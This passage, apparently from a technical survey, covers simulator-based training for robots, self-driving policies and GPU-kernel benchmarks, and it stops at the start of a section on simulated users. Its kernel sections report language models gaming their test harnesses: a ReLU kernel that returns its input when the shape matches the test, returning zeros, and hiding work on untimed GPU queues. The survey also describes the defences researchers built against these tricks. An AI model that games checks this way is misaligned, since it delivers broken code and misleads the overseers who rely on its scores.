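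A possible alternative is to adjust the simulator until its motions match recordings of the real robot. An earlier method, SimOpt, does this and solved the pendulum task in most cases. But it sometimes chose extreme settings, which produced a useless policy, and the poor recordings from that policy then skewed the next adjustment.

In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice of randomisation ranges matters by moving policies for two simulated walking robots from one physics simulator to another. Optimised ranges raised the average return by 102% for one robot and 80% for the other. The baseline was easy to beat because it gave every parameter the same variance, and the experiment used no real robot.

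Once real trials have influenced the ranges, they are part of training, so the final policy needs new trials to evaluate it. Those trials only show how well the policy works on that particular robot, and the decline of OpenAI's earlier policy suggests that a change of hardware can matter a lot.

### What wide ranges cost

A policy that can't detect which setting it is in has to compromise. Suppose the right action equals an unknown friction value that is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width $w$, and the loss is the squared distance from the right action. The best fixed choice is the middle of the range, with an average loss of $w^2/12$, so doubling the range quadruples the average loss. For one robot, the loss is the squared distance between its right action and that middle. Widening the range equally on both sides leaves this robot's loss unchanged, but widening it on one side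 moves the middle and can make the policy worse for that robot.

A policy with memory can avoid much of this loss by observing how the robot responds and adjusting to it. OpenAI's hand used a network with memory, and Akkaya and colleagues found signs that it adapted during a trial. The policies for the plate and the cart had no memory. Of these, EPOpt's did better under difficult conditions such as low friction but performed somewhat worse at the ordinary settings. It was cautious because EPOpt focuses on bad outcomes, and wider ranges would make the worst outcomes even worse.

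Wide ranges can also prevent learning. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four different widths. Training took longer with wider ranges, and a policy whose ranges widened gradually learned faster than all four. They suspect that if a task is hard enough and the ranges are wide enough, the policy would never get enough reward to start learning.

Some combinations of values, such as a heavy pole with a weak motor, may have no solution. Automatic widening limits this problem because it narrows a range again when the policy fails there. But it can't distinguish an impossible setting from one the policy has not mastered yet. If the real robot has a setting the policy has not mastered, that setting stays outside the training ranges.

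### Physics that the simulator lacks

Varying a simulator's parameters does not expose a policy to processes the simulator leaves out. In the balancing experiments, every policy lost more performance on the real cart than on the real plate. Muratore and colleagues suspect that the cart's badly worn plastic gear was the cause. Varying the gear's radius in their simulator made little difference to any policy, but the simulator did not model the wear.

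OpenAI's team identified a similar problem with its robot hand. The last two joints of each finger share a tendon. In the original simulator, both joints moved by about the same amount, but in the real finger the joint nearer the palm bends first. No choice of friction or mass would have reproduced this order. Akkaya and colleagues added the missing tendon and pulleys to the simulator and adjusted them to match recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly.

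They added disturbances generated by random neural networks to account for effects they had not identified. The reasoning is the same as for Jakobi's random wall readings. If the designer doesn't know the true behaviour, the policy should learn not to depend on any particular version of it. This approach works only if the real effect resembles a disturbance the networks can produce.

### When the loss has a bound

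Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove limits on how much return a policy can lose when it moves to the real robot. They compare it with the best policy for that robot over an episode of $H$ steps. Their results require several conditions:

- The real environment is one of the simulated ones.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return over all of these environments.
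- The policy can use everything it has observed so far in the episode.
- In each environment, a suitable policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.
- If there are infinitely many environments, training has a positive probability of drawing one close to the real one, and the policy's return changes smoothly between nearby environments.

The requirement on training removes the problem that SPOTA addresses, because a policy that is optimal over the whole distribution of environments has not overfitted a sample of them. The policy still loses some performance because the real environment is unknown.

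The proof first bounds the trained policy's loss in the real environment. Suppose there are $M$ environments, and some policy loses at most $C$ in each. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses add up to at most $MC$. Since no loss is negative, the loss in the real environment can't exceed $MC$. It is then enough to construct one policy with a small $C$. When the environments are clearly different, this policy can explore until it identifies its environment and then act optimally.

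For $M$ environments that may be hard to tell apart, the resulting bound on the loss is of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \ln(MH)}.$$

The loss per step thus approaches zero as episodes get longer. If every pair of environments differs by at least a fixed amount in the outcome of at least one action, the bound grows only as a power of $\ln H$. Without memory, the policy could not identify its environment, and the loss could grow in proportion to $H$. The loss can also grow this fast if the robot can't return from some states, because exploring is then dangerous.

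The bound is very loose at realistic episode lengths. With $D = M = 10$ and a constant factor of 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss until an episode lasts about 1.7 million steps. OpenAI's robot hand, which makes 12.5 decisions per second, would take 37 hours to reach that length.

For infinitely many environments, the bound's main term is divided by the probability of drawing one close to the real robot. If a designer doubles the ranges of 20 independent parameters, that probability falls by a factor of about a million, and the bound gets worse accordingly. On OpenAI's hand, however, wider ranges went together with better results. The theorem covers the worst case, in which training on distant settings does not help the policy in the real one.

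Many robot tasks also violate the conditions. A real robot with a worn gear that the simulator doesn't model is outside the set of simulated robots, and a robot hand that has dropped its block can't pick it up again. A policy can still succeed on hardware without such a guarantee. A drone can't recover from a serious crash either, but the 2026 drone-racing policy from the previous section flew unfamiliar tracks on a real drone.

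## Simulated driving: how many traffic scenes, and how many dangerous ones

A driving simulator has to model other drivers as well as the physics of driving. Designers usually replay the recorded movements of real vehicles, steer the simulated vehicles with a fixed rule, or have copies of the policy being trained drive all the vehicles, which is called self-play.

### Ten thousand recorded scenes

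*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) tested how many scenes a driving policy needs. The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each scene supplies a road map and the vehicles' starting positions, and each vehicle's goal is the place where it ended up in the recording. One policy drives up to 64 vehicles at once, each from its own viewpoint. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for touching the edge of the road. The policy network has about 50,000 weights and no memory.

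They trained on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes and tested on 10,000 others. With 10,000 or more training scenes, they found no significant gap between training and test scores. The paper plots the results for all four training set sizes but gives exact scores only for 10,000.

| Share of vehicles that | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| Collided | 0.38% | 0.44% |
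| Left the road | 0.26% | 0.31% |

Each difference is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain it. The high scores are partly due to vehicles that started next to their goals and only had to stay put. Among vehicles with more than two metres to drive, 99.4% arrived, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. About 9% of the test scenes contained at least one failure, and the policy crashed roughly once per half hour of driving.

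Ten thousand scenes is far below the worst-case requirement in the PEGASUS section, but each scene contains more than one task. The full training set averages about 33 vehicles per scene, so 10,000 scenes contain more than 300,000 start-goal pairs, although many of those vehicles barely move. Self-play adds variety because the traffic in a scene changes as the policy driving it improves.

A later paper by the same lead author, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), gives scores for each size. The researchers used a network with memory and 650,000 weights, and added pedestrians and cyclists. They also made the test harder by picking, from 10,000 held-out scenes, the 200 in which the test car's recorded path crossed other paths most often. The policy drove only the test car. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal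 without colliding or leaving the road. A collision counted as the test car's fault if it drove into something in front of it.

| Training scenes | Success, replayed traffic | Success, rule-based traffic | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 30% | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| 100 | 60% | 58% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 84% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
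| 10,000 | 89% | 88% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 89% | 4.9% | 3.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 1,000 scenes. Going from 10,000 to 50,000 scenes raised success by less than two points and did not reduce at-fault collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that vehicles interact too rarely in nine-second scenes, so the policy seldom practises difficult encounters.

### Goals behind the car

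In the 2025 paper, Cornelisse and colleagues also tested a manoeuvre that the recordings rarely contain, by moving the goals behind the vehicles in 13 test scenes with 27 vehicles. The policy had reached every goal in the original scenes, but it reached 53.5% of the moved goals. The result varied so much between scenes that the standard error is about 11 points.

About 0.7% of vehicles in the training data made a U-turn and 1.1% drove backwards, or roughly 2,300 and 3,600 vehicles per 10,000 scenes. But most of the reversing vehicles were just pulling out of a parking space, and goals that required a complex U-turn were very scarce. A count of "reversing" scenes would have been a misleading measure of scenario coverage.

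Fifteen minutes of further training on the 13 altered scenes raised the success rate on them to 100%. The policy had practised on these same scenes, so the result doesn't show whether it had learned to turn round in general or had memorised the 13 cases.

### Why replayed traffic is a fixed script

The drivers in a recording were reacting to one another and to the driver whose place the policy takes. Suppose a van slowed to let that driver merge. In the replay, the van slows at the same moment even if the policy hangs back or has already cut across the lane.

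A policy can exploit this in two ways. It can memorise when this van slows, which will fail in a new scene. Or it can learn that other cars never react to it, so a gap that is about to open will open whatever it does. This second pattern is a simulator quirk that holds in every replayed scene but not on a road, so testing on new recordings catches only the memorised timing.

Some designers accept this limitation to get a clear reward. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards the policy at every step for staying close to the human driver's recorded path. If the other cars reacted to the policy, that path might no longer be sensible to follow.

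Replaying recorded traffic can make a driving policy look better or worse than it is. *REINS* (2026) tested two driving systems on recorded motorway traffic, then made nearby cars react according to a rule. Collision rates rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for one system and from 12.8% to 15.4% for the other. But *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that replayed cars cause many collisions when the tested car departs from its recorded path, while learned models of traffic cause far fewer. For example, a replayed car can hit the tested car from behind if the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did.

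### Replay, rules and self-play compared

Policies perform better in tests with the kind of traffic they were trained in. In the 2026 experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies against replay alone, and these caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of held-out replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% when copies of the policy drove every vehicle. A policy trained purely by self-play caused collisions in 2.1% of replayed scenes, while its rate among its own copies was 1.0%, counting collisions of every kind.

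A self-play policy can rely on habits that only its copies share. Without human data, the policy drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing a scene in 38 steps on average. Cornelisse and colleagues penalised it for departing from a model of human driving fitted to just 30 minutes of recordings. The average rose to 64 steps, and collision rates fell to 0.7% in replayed traffic and 0.2% among copies of the policy. It still did worse in replayed traffic than policies trained there.

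*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) checks for shared habits by pairing policies trained with different learner seeds. The gains from its training method persisted in these pairings and against replayed traffic.

A policy could also learn to exploit regularities in rule-based traffic. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common rule, sets a car's acceleration so that it keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. A policy could learn from this that it is safe to cut in because the car behind always brakes. Models trained to imitate recorded drivers are less predictable, but *TerraZero* (2026) notes that most of them either ignore the policy's car or react to it less well as a run gets longer.

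Mixing reactive and replayed traffic may help. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) got its most robust results from training with half of each. Fully reactive training did over 23% better than replay on collisions in the first second of a test, but replay did better between the fourth and sixth seconds. The choice made little difference in *SimScale* (2025), where reactive training data raised the scores of two driving networks from 43.7 to 44.4 and from 45.6 to 46.7.

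### How generators create near-collisions

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so researchers also make them artificially. An adversarial generator rewrites the path of one vehicle so that it threatens the policy's car. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, compared several generators on Waymo scenes. Most of them work roughly as follows:

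1. Run the current policy in a recorded scene and save its path.
2. Use a model trained on human driving to propose paths for a nearby vehicle, for example 32 of them.
3. Choose a path that is likely to hit the policy's car or come close to it.
4. Restart the scene with the vehicle on its new path.

One generator, CAT, picks the path with the highest probability of a collision. A simpler rule-based one draws a smooth curve through points on the policy's expected path. Nie and colleagues' generator, SAGE, first makes the driving model more likely to produce threatening but plausible paths. It gives a crash at time $t$ in a scene of length $T$ a score of $10(1 - t/T)$, and a miss a score of $e^{-0.2d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance in metres between the two vehicles' centres. A crash three seconds into a nine-second scene scores 6.7, and a miss by five metres scores 0.37. SAGE also subtracts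 penalties for violent or unnatural movement, and ranks any path that leaves the road below every path that stays on it.

These attacks are still scripted, because the attacking car can't adjust once the episode starts. Against a car that repeats its recorded path, the rule-based generator caused a crash in every scene, CAT in 95% and SAGE in 76%. Against a trained policy, which can brake or swerve, the crash rates fell to 66%, 30% and 28%. SAGE's attacks were much more plausible, with an average penalty for crossing solid lines of 1.1, compared with 7.7 for the rule-based generator and 9.1 for CAT.

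### What stress training does to ordinary driving

Nie and colleagues trained policies on 300 scenes and tested them on 70 others, both as recorded and with attacks added. One policy trained only on replay, one on rule-based attacks and one on CAT's attacks. The policy trained with SAGE got a mixture of ordinary replay and episodes with an attack. The share of episodes with an attack rose from 10% to 90% by the halfway point of training, and the attacks became more aggressive.

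| Training | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Speed in ordinary scenes, relative to replay training | Route completed, SAGE attacks | Collisions, SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 72% | 23% | 100% | 62% | 44% |
| Rule-based attacks | 63% | 13% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| CAT attacks | 67% | 18% | 80% | 58% | 37% |
| SAGE mixture | 77% | 16% | 103% | 69% | 31% |

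The policy trained on rule-based attacks had the fewest collisions in ordinary scenes, but it drove a third slower and covered less of its route. Training on CAT's attacks had similar but milder effects. The policy trained on the SAGE mixture did better in ordinary scenes than the one trained on replay. With 70 test scenes, a collision rate of 20% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

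Some simple arithmetic shows how stress training can make a policy too cautious. Suppose driving slowly costs $c$ points in an ordinary scene and saves $g$ points in a dangerous one, and a share $p$ of training scenes is dangerous. Driving slowly everywhere raises the average score if

$$pg > (1-p)c.$$

If 1% of scenes are dangerous, driving slowly raises the average reward only if it gains more than 99 times as much in a dangerous scene as it loses in an ordinary one. If 90% are dangerous, it raises the average reward even if it loses almost nine times as much in an ordinary scene as it gains in a dangerous one.

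The trade-off disappears if the policy can recognise danger in time, because it can then drive normally until another car starts to drift into its lane. This may explain part of the difference between the generators. In a plausible attack, the other car gives the kind of warning a real driver gives, but when a car suddenly swerves across a solid line, the policy has few defences except driving slowly all the time. However, SAGE's training also used a gradual schedule, whereas Nie and colleagues describe the other two sets of attacks as more static, so the experiment can't separate the effect of plausibility from that of the schedule.

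Another possible explanation for the gain in ordinary driving is that the attack generator simply added variety, because it keeps producing new versions of a scene. The policy trained on replay saw the same 300 scripts at least 37 times each in its million training steps, and the scene-count experiments suggest that 300 scenes are too few. The study didn't train a policy on equally varied but harmless versions, which would have tested this explanation.

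### Policies that fit one kind of danger

Nie and colleagues also tested each policy on the other generators' attacks. The policy trained on CAT's attacks collided in 30% of CAT's scenes and 39% of the rule-based ones. The policy trained on rule-based attacks collided in 29% of the rule-based scenes and 35% of CAT's. Both had partly fitted their own generator's style, but they still did better on unfamiliar attacks than the policy trained on replay, which collided in 45–46% of the scenes in each set. The SAGE policy had the second-lowest collision rate on each set, close behind the policy trained on that set's attacks.

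*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that attackers who only seek collisions leave other weaknesses untouched, such as running off the road while avoiding a car. Its attacker tries to lower the policy's whole return. If $J_k$ is the policy's estimated return against candidate path $k$, the attacker chooses that path with probability

$$\frac{e^{-J_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-J_j/\tau}}.$$

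Suppose three paths would leave the policy with returns of 20, 50 and 60. The attacker picks the most damaging path 94% of the time with $\tau = 10$ and only half the time with $\tau = 50$, so a larger $\tau$ keeps the training varied. The attacker also keeps learning, because a fixed one stops finding weaknesses as the policy improves. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach, adapting whole scenes to the learner, and reports success rates 9% higher than its baselines' in light traffic and 21% higher in dense traffic.

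A set of stress scenarios also needs cases where stopping is wrong, because otherwise a policy that always brakes gets a perfect score. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, therefore vary one factor at a time across the point where the right action changes. In one test, two parked cars narrow a corridor from 3.64 metres to nothing in 12 steps, and the last four widths are too narrow to pass. Their measure averages how often the driving system passes cleanly where it can and how often it stops where it can't, so a system that always stops scores 0.5. Over several such tests, the best learned system scored 0.60 and a rule-based expert 0.74. Systems that reliably stopped at a blocked corridor still rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic, so doing well on one test of this kind is weak evidence of doing well on another.

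CARLA, the simulator used in these tests, usually scores a run by multiplying progress along the route by a penalty for violations, so a system can score higher by hitting an obstacle than by stopping. At the impassable widths, a system called SimLingo hit the parked cars in every run and averaged 52.2, while the four systems that consistently stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Hitting the cars doesn't always score higher, since another system, BridgeDrive, also hit them every time but averaged only 36.1. If used as a reward, this score could still train a policy to force its way past obstacles, and adding more scenes with the same scoring would not correct that.

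### One simulator and one dataset

The held-out scenes in the scene-count experiments came from the same dataset as the training scenes and ran in the same simulator, so the experiments measure only the memorised-draws term of the first section's identity, not the other two terms. Cornelisse and colleagues say that a method could appear to need little data because the Waymo scenes are so similar to each other.

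The scenes also share several simplifications. They last nine seconds, and the policy gets a list of positions and speeds instead of camera images. The 2025 experiment left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights. *GPUDrive* (2024), which describes the simulator used in that experiment, reports that mislabelled road edges put some goals beyond a barrier that cars aren't allowed to cross. In the 2025 experiment, a vehicle could keep driving after touching an edge, so it would still earn 0.25 points if it touched an edge once and then reached its goal. A policy could therefore learn to cross these edges and be rewarded for it in both training and test scenes.

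Testing on a different dataset can reveal more. *ScenarioNet* (2023) trained policies on 40,000 artificial scenes and tested them on real ones from the nuPlan collection. The policies had not learned to drive at high speed and often ran out of time. Training on the same number of scenes, half artificial and half real, gave evidence that artificial scenes can help when they add variety to real ones. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) trains on Waymo scenes and tests on two other collections, nuPlan and Argoverse 2. Both tests replay recorded traffic, so they cannot show how other drivers would respond to the policy.

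## GPU programs scored on narrow test inputs

A simulator can also score computer programs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that tells it how to carry out an operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, so several teams have trained language models to write them, using measured speed as the reward. The scoring program, called the test harness, runs each kernel on a real GPU rather than a simulated one. But the harness also generates the kernel's input numbers, which can be much less varied than those in real use.

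### How KernelBench scores a kernel

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks: 100 single operations (level 1), 100 short sequences of operations (level 2) and 50 complete neural networks (level 3). Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The language model has to write a faster program that gives the same results. The harness scores it in two steps:

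1. It generates five random inputs, runs both programs on each and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance.
2. If they agree, it runs each program 100 times and divides the reference's average time by the new program's. A speedup of 2 means that the new program takes half as long.

Each task contains a short function that generates inputs with a fixed shape, such as the number of rows and columns, and a fixed distribution of numbers. Only the numbers change from one input to the next. The prompt includes this function, which gives the language model both the shape and the range of the test inputs. The paper doesn't specify the environment seeds.

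Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each to find out whether five inputs were enough. The 50 kernels that passed the first five inputs passed all 100, and the 19 that produced wrong values failed every time. The others crashed, didn't compile or gave outputs of the wrong shape. More seeds therefore made no difference for these kernels. However, all the inputs for a task came from the same distribution, so the experiment could not detect kernels that fail on inputs from outside that distribution.

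*KernelBench v0.1*, a later revision by the Stanford group behind the benchmark, Scaling Intelligence Lab, enlarged many inputs because dozens of tasks had finished so quickly that the overhead of starting a kernel could make up most of the measured time. The revision also added an optional generator that draws inputs from several distributions. According to the announcement, the default is the normal distribution, which produces negative and positive numbers equally often, but at least one task in current use does not follow this default.

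### Returning the input unchanged

That task is ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

A copy of the ReLU task posted as *example torchcode*, apparently from the original benchmark, draws 16 rows of 16,384 numbers from a normal distribution. Sakana AI, a company that works on automated kernel writing, used the same size and distribution for a similar operation. The current ReLU task has 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The distribution probably changed when the size did.

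ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written a program that exploits this. The program returns the input unchanged if it has the exact shape used in the test, and otherwise runs a proper ReLU kernel. It passed the correctness check and scored a 374-fold speedup.

Suppose a kernel gives wrong results on a share $f$ of the inputs that the generator can produce. The probability that it passes $n$ random tests is

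$$(1-f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.01$, the kernel passes all five tests 95% of the time, but it passes all thousand tests only 0.004% of the time. For the ReLU shortcut, $f$ is zero because no seed produces a negative number, even though each input contains 1.6 billion numbers. In the first section's terms, this is a loss from narrow scenarios. Changing the shape wouldn't expose the shortcut either, because the program would switch to its correct kernel. Negating the inputs exposes it, because the correct output is then zero everywhere and the program returns negative numbers.

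Comparing the result with the limits of the hardware would also have raised suspicion, and Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends doing this for every result. A real ReLU kernel has to read 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write as many back, which is about 12.9 gigabytes. An H100 GPU can move 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. The reference takes 6.97 milliseconds on that GPU, so the largest possible speedup is about 1.8 times.

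Zhang and colleagues call the program deliberate reward hacking because its shape check matches the test exactly. The harness ran as written and a clean copy would produce the same score, so this is not tampering in the sense used in the first section.

### Four input ranges and seven models

KernelBench-Verified tests each kernel on four versions of the inputs. A kernel has to pass all four, but the harness measures its speed only on the original version.

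| Inputs | Errors they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and rounding errors with larger numbers |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Errors near zero, such as division by a tiny variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that assume positive numbers |

Negating the inputs caught the most failures, but rescaling them also caught honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is algebraically correct, but it can lose most of its precision when the two quantities are nearly equal. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the larger ones and 0.089 on the smaller ones.

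In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, three Claude models, two Gemini models and Kimi K2.6. Each model wrote five programs per task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. This rule favours shortcuts, because one successful shortcut among the five programs becomes the reported result.

They excluded three of the 250 tasks because the reference always outputs zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, for speedups of 34 to 235 times. Those programs would pass on any test inputs because zero is the right answer. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had already filtered out lower-quality tasks. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab, it removed 43, for reasons such as outputs close to zero or outputs that barely changed with the seed.

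### How much of the drop came from the inputs

Under the original protocol, GPT-5.5's programs ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average (geometric mean). Under the new protocol they ran 0.88 times as fast, which was the best result among the seven models. However, Zhang and colleagues had also changed the reference.

The original harness ran PyTorch without TF32, a mode that rounds numbers slightly so that the GPU can multiply matrices on faster circuits. A generated program that used TF32 therefore looked like a clever improvement, even if it only did what any engineer could do with one line of code. This is a simulator quirk, since the slow PyTorch reference was the same in every test.

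On level 2, the faster reference alone lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then lowered it to 0.85. On level 1, the new inputs lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then lowered it to 0.90. The ReLU program accounts for a noticeable part of the drop from the new inputs, since replacing one speedup of 374 among 100 tasks with a speedup of 1 lowers the geometric mean by about 6%. On level 3, GPT-5.5's final speedup was 0.92.

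Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks that each change affected. A task counted under "reference" if the faster reference at least halved some model's speedup, and under "inputs" if some model's program passed the original test but failed one of the four.

| Level | Reference only | Inputs only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 2: short sequences | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
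| 3: complete networks | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 tasks | 53 | 29 | 6 | 162 |

Narrow inputs thus mattered mainly for single operations, where skipping the work is easiest. The 35 tasks in the "inputs" and "both" columns include ordinary rounding errors, so not all of them involve cheating.

GPT-5.5 reached an average speedup of 1.63 on level 2 in BF16, a less precise number format for which the reference already uses the fast circuits, so the low scores don't mean that the models can't write fast kernels.

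The tolerance also affects the scores. When Zhang and colleagues tightened it from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The stricter check mostly removed slow kernels that add up many numbers, which normally causes small rounding differences. Because the average includes only correct programs, a harder test can raise it. *KernelBench-Verified* gives the benchmark's default tolerance as 0.0001, while *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes a system that writes kernels, reports tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. Speedups from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

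### Shortcuts that passed all four tests

After both changes, 453 programs were still faster than the reference. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read each program's code, and both flagged the same six. The researchers inspected these six and classed four as real shortcuts.

One of the four programs, written by Kimi K2.6, was 8.3 times as fast as the reference. The task compares a large table of predictions with a list of targets and averages the errors. The program matched the targets to the rows of the table instead of the columns. Because the test draws predictions and targets independently, this gives almost the same average as the correct calculation in all four input ranges. The two averages would differ if the predictions were related to the targets, as any useful model's would be.

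Another program, by GPT-5.5, multiplies the numbers along a row and records the running product. Once the product reaches zero, it stops multiplying and fills the rest of the row with zeros. When all the numbers are between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the computer to represent and rounds to zero within about 150 of the 32,768 steps, so the program skips almost all the work. Zhang and colleagues call this a hack, but the output is correct for any finite numbers. The 4.3-fold speedup does not generalise, because the program would have to do most of the multiplications on numbers close to 1. Only timing it on other ranges would reveal this.

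For these four tasks, the researchers removed the input function from the prompt and asked for new programs. None of the new programs used the shortcuts. The researchers did not do this for the whole benchmark, partly because it would have required writing a new description of the inputs for every task.

### Why the shapes stayed fixed

The other two flagged programs had tensor sizes written into the code. For example, a program for a network layer with 64 channels contained a loop that always ran 64 times. A fixed count lets the compiler write out all 64 steps and keep intermediate results in the GPU's fastest memory. The program was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues consider this specialisation legitimate because human engineers do the same, so they kept the tensor sizes fixed to avoid penalising it.

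*Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a formal language for specifying what a kernel must do. It argues that a kernel should implement its operation for every shape in a declared class, and that tests should include shapes the model has not seen. One of its case studies is Sakana AI's kernel-writing system, whose average speedup on 200 tasks fell from 3.13x to 1.49x once the company excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some of the faulty kernels had hard-coded outputs for particular inputs.

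The right choice depends on how people will use the kernel. A company that serves one neural network knows the input shapes in advance but not the numbers, so it can use a kernel that works for only one shape, but usually not one that works only for positive numbers. A kernel can also check its input's shape in almost no time and switch to a general version if the shape is unfamiliar. Checking that 1.6 billion numbers are all positive would mean reading every one, which is a large part of the work ReLU already does.

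This argument applies only to kernels that handle other shapes safely or never receive them. The 64-step loop would skip any channels beyond the 64th without raising an error. If users will run a kernel on many shapes, the tests should cover many of them for both correctness and speed.

### When the score becomes a training reward

KernelBench-Verified tested models that had finished training and got no feedback from the harness. GPT-5.5 could have worked out the ReLU shortcut from the input function in its prompt. In a training run, the score changes the model's weights, so a shortcut that one attempt finds by accident becomes more common in later attempts. The language model is the policy in this setting, and the kernels are its actions. The model can overfit to its training tasks, as well as producing kernels that overfit to their test inputs.

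Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model with 32 billion weights on 180 KernelBench tasks. A program that failed the correctness check scored zero, and a correct one scored

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}.$$

In early experiments, smaller models often copied the reference program, or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on the reference when it failed. The training method made this worse because it adjusts the scores of several attempts at the same task by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If one of 16 attempts scores above zero and the rest score zero, its adjusted score is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however large the original score was. In that case, a copy of the reference with no speedup gets as much reinforcement as an excellent kernel.

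Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable starting model, which wrote enough correct kernels to compete with the copies. They also gave a score of zero to programs that called PyTorch's own operations or contained a fallback. The harness had run the reference first, so the new program could receive the same memory with the right answer still in it and pass after computing only part of the output. They fixed this by running the new program first.

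On 100 tasks not used in training, the share of tasks with a correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup rose from 0.53 to 1.10. These figures count the best of 16 attempts, each with eight rounds of revision. They are good evidence that the model had not just memorised its training tasks. But most of the new tasks combined the same kinds of operations as the training tasks, and all ran in the same harness, so they could not show whether the model relied on a quirk of the harness. Baronio and colleagues note that the speedups hold only for the given input sizes on one type of GPU.

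*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a larger problem with timing. GPUs can process several queues of work at once, but the harness timed only the main queue. In an early version of training, 82 of 250 generated programs moved work to other queues, which produced an apparent 18-fold speedup overall. Telling the model not to do this was not enough, so the researchers changed the harness to wait for every queue and to check that a program had produced its output before the clock stopped.

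Several of their other changes limit the effect of exploits that nobody has found yet. They cap the adjusted score at 1.5, so the single success in the example above would count for 1.5 instead of 3.9. When a score jumps, a second language model inspects the code, using similar past exploits as examples. If a speedup exceeds 3 or is more than twice the previous best, they measure it again on another GPU of the same type. This also reduces the optimisation bias from timing noise, because one lucky measurement is no longer enough.

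Li and colleagues found five random inputs per kernel insufficient and used 1,000. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, 100 inputs gave the same verdicts as five, but those kernels came from models that had not been trained on the test. Training can favour programs that fail only occasionally. Li and colleagues describe programs that reused old results and sometimes passed because those results were within the tolerance of the correct ones. More inputs help catch such programs, but even 1,000 would not expose the ReLU shortcut.

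Later harnesses build in similar defences. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit (259 cases) was to compute at lower precision and convert the result back, which can pass if the tolerance is loose. *CANN Bench* (2026) hides some test cases from the model, and *MusaCoder* (2026), a training run on another company's GPUs, separates cheating from ordinary failures in its feedback. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside the complete software that would use it, because testing it alone can miss how it behaves there.

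Adding KernelBench-Verified's four input ranges to a training reward would be useful, but they would then no longer be held-out scenarios. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which range it failed could adjust its program to that range without fixing the underlying error.

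## Language models trained against simulated users and model judges

A chatbot that books flights or handles refunds can learn by trial and error only if someone talks to it. Developers usually have a second language model play the customer. If no program can check the outcome, a third model often scores the conversation. The chatbot, which papers in this area call the agent or assistant, is the policy, and the other two models are part of the simulator.

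### How a language model plays the user

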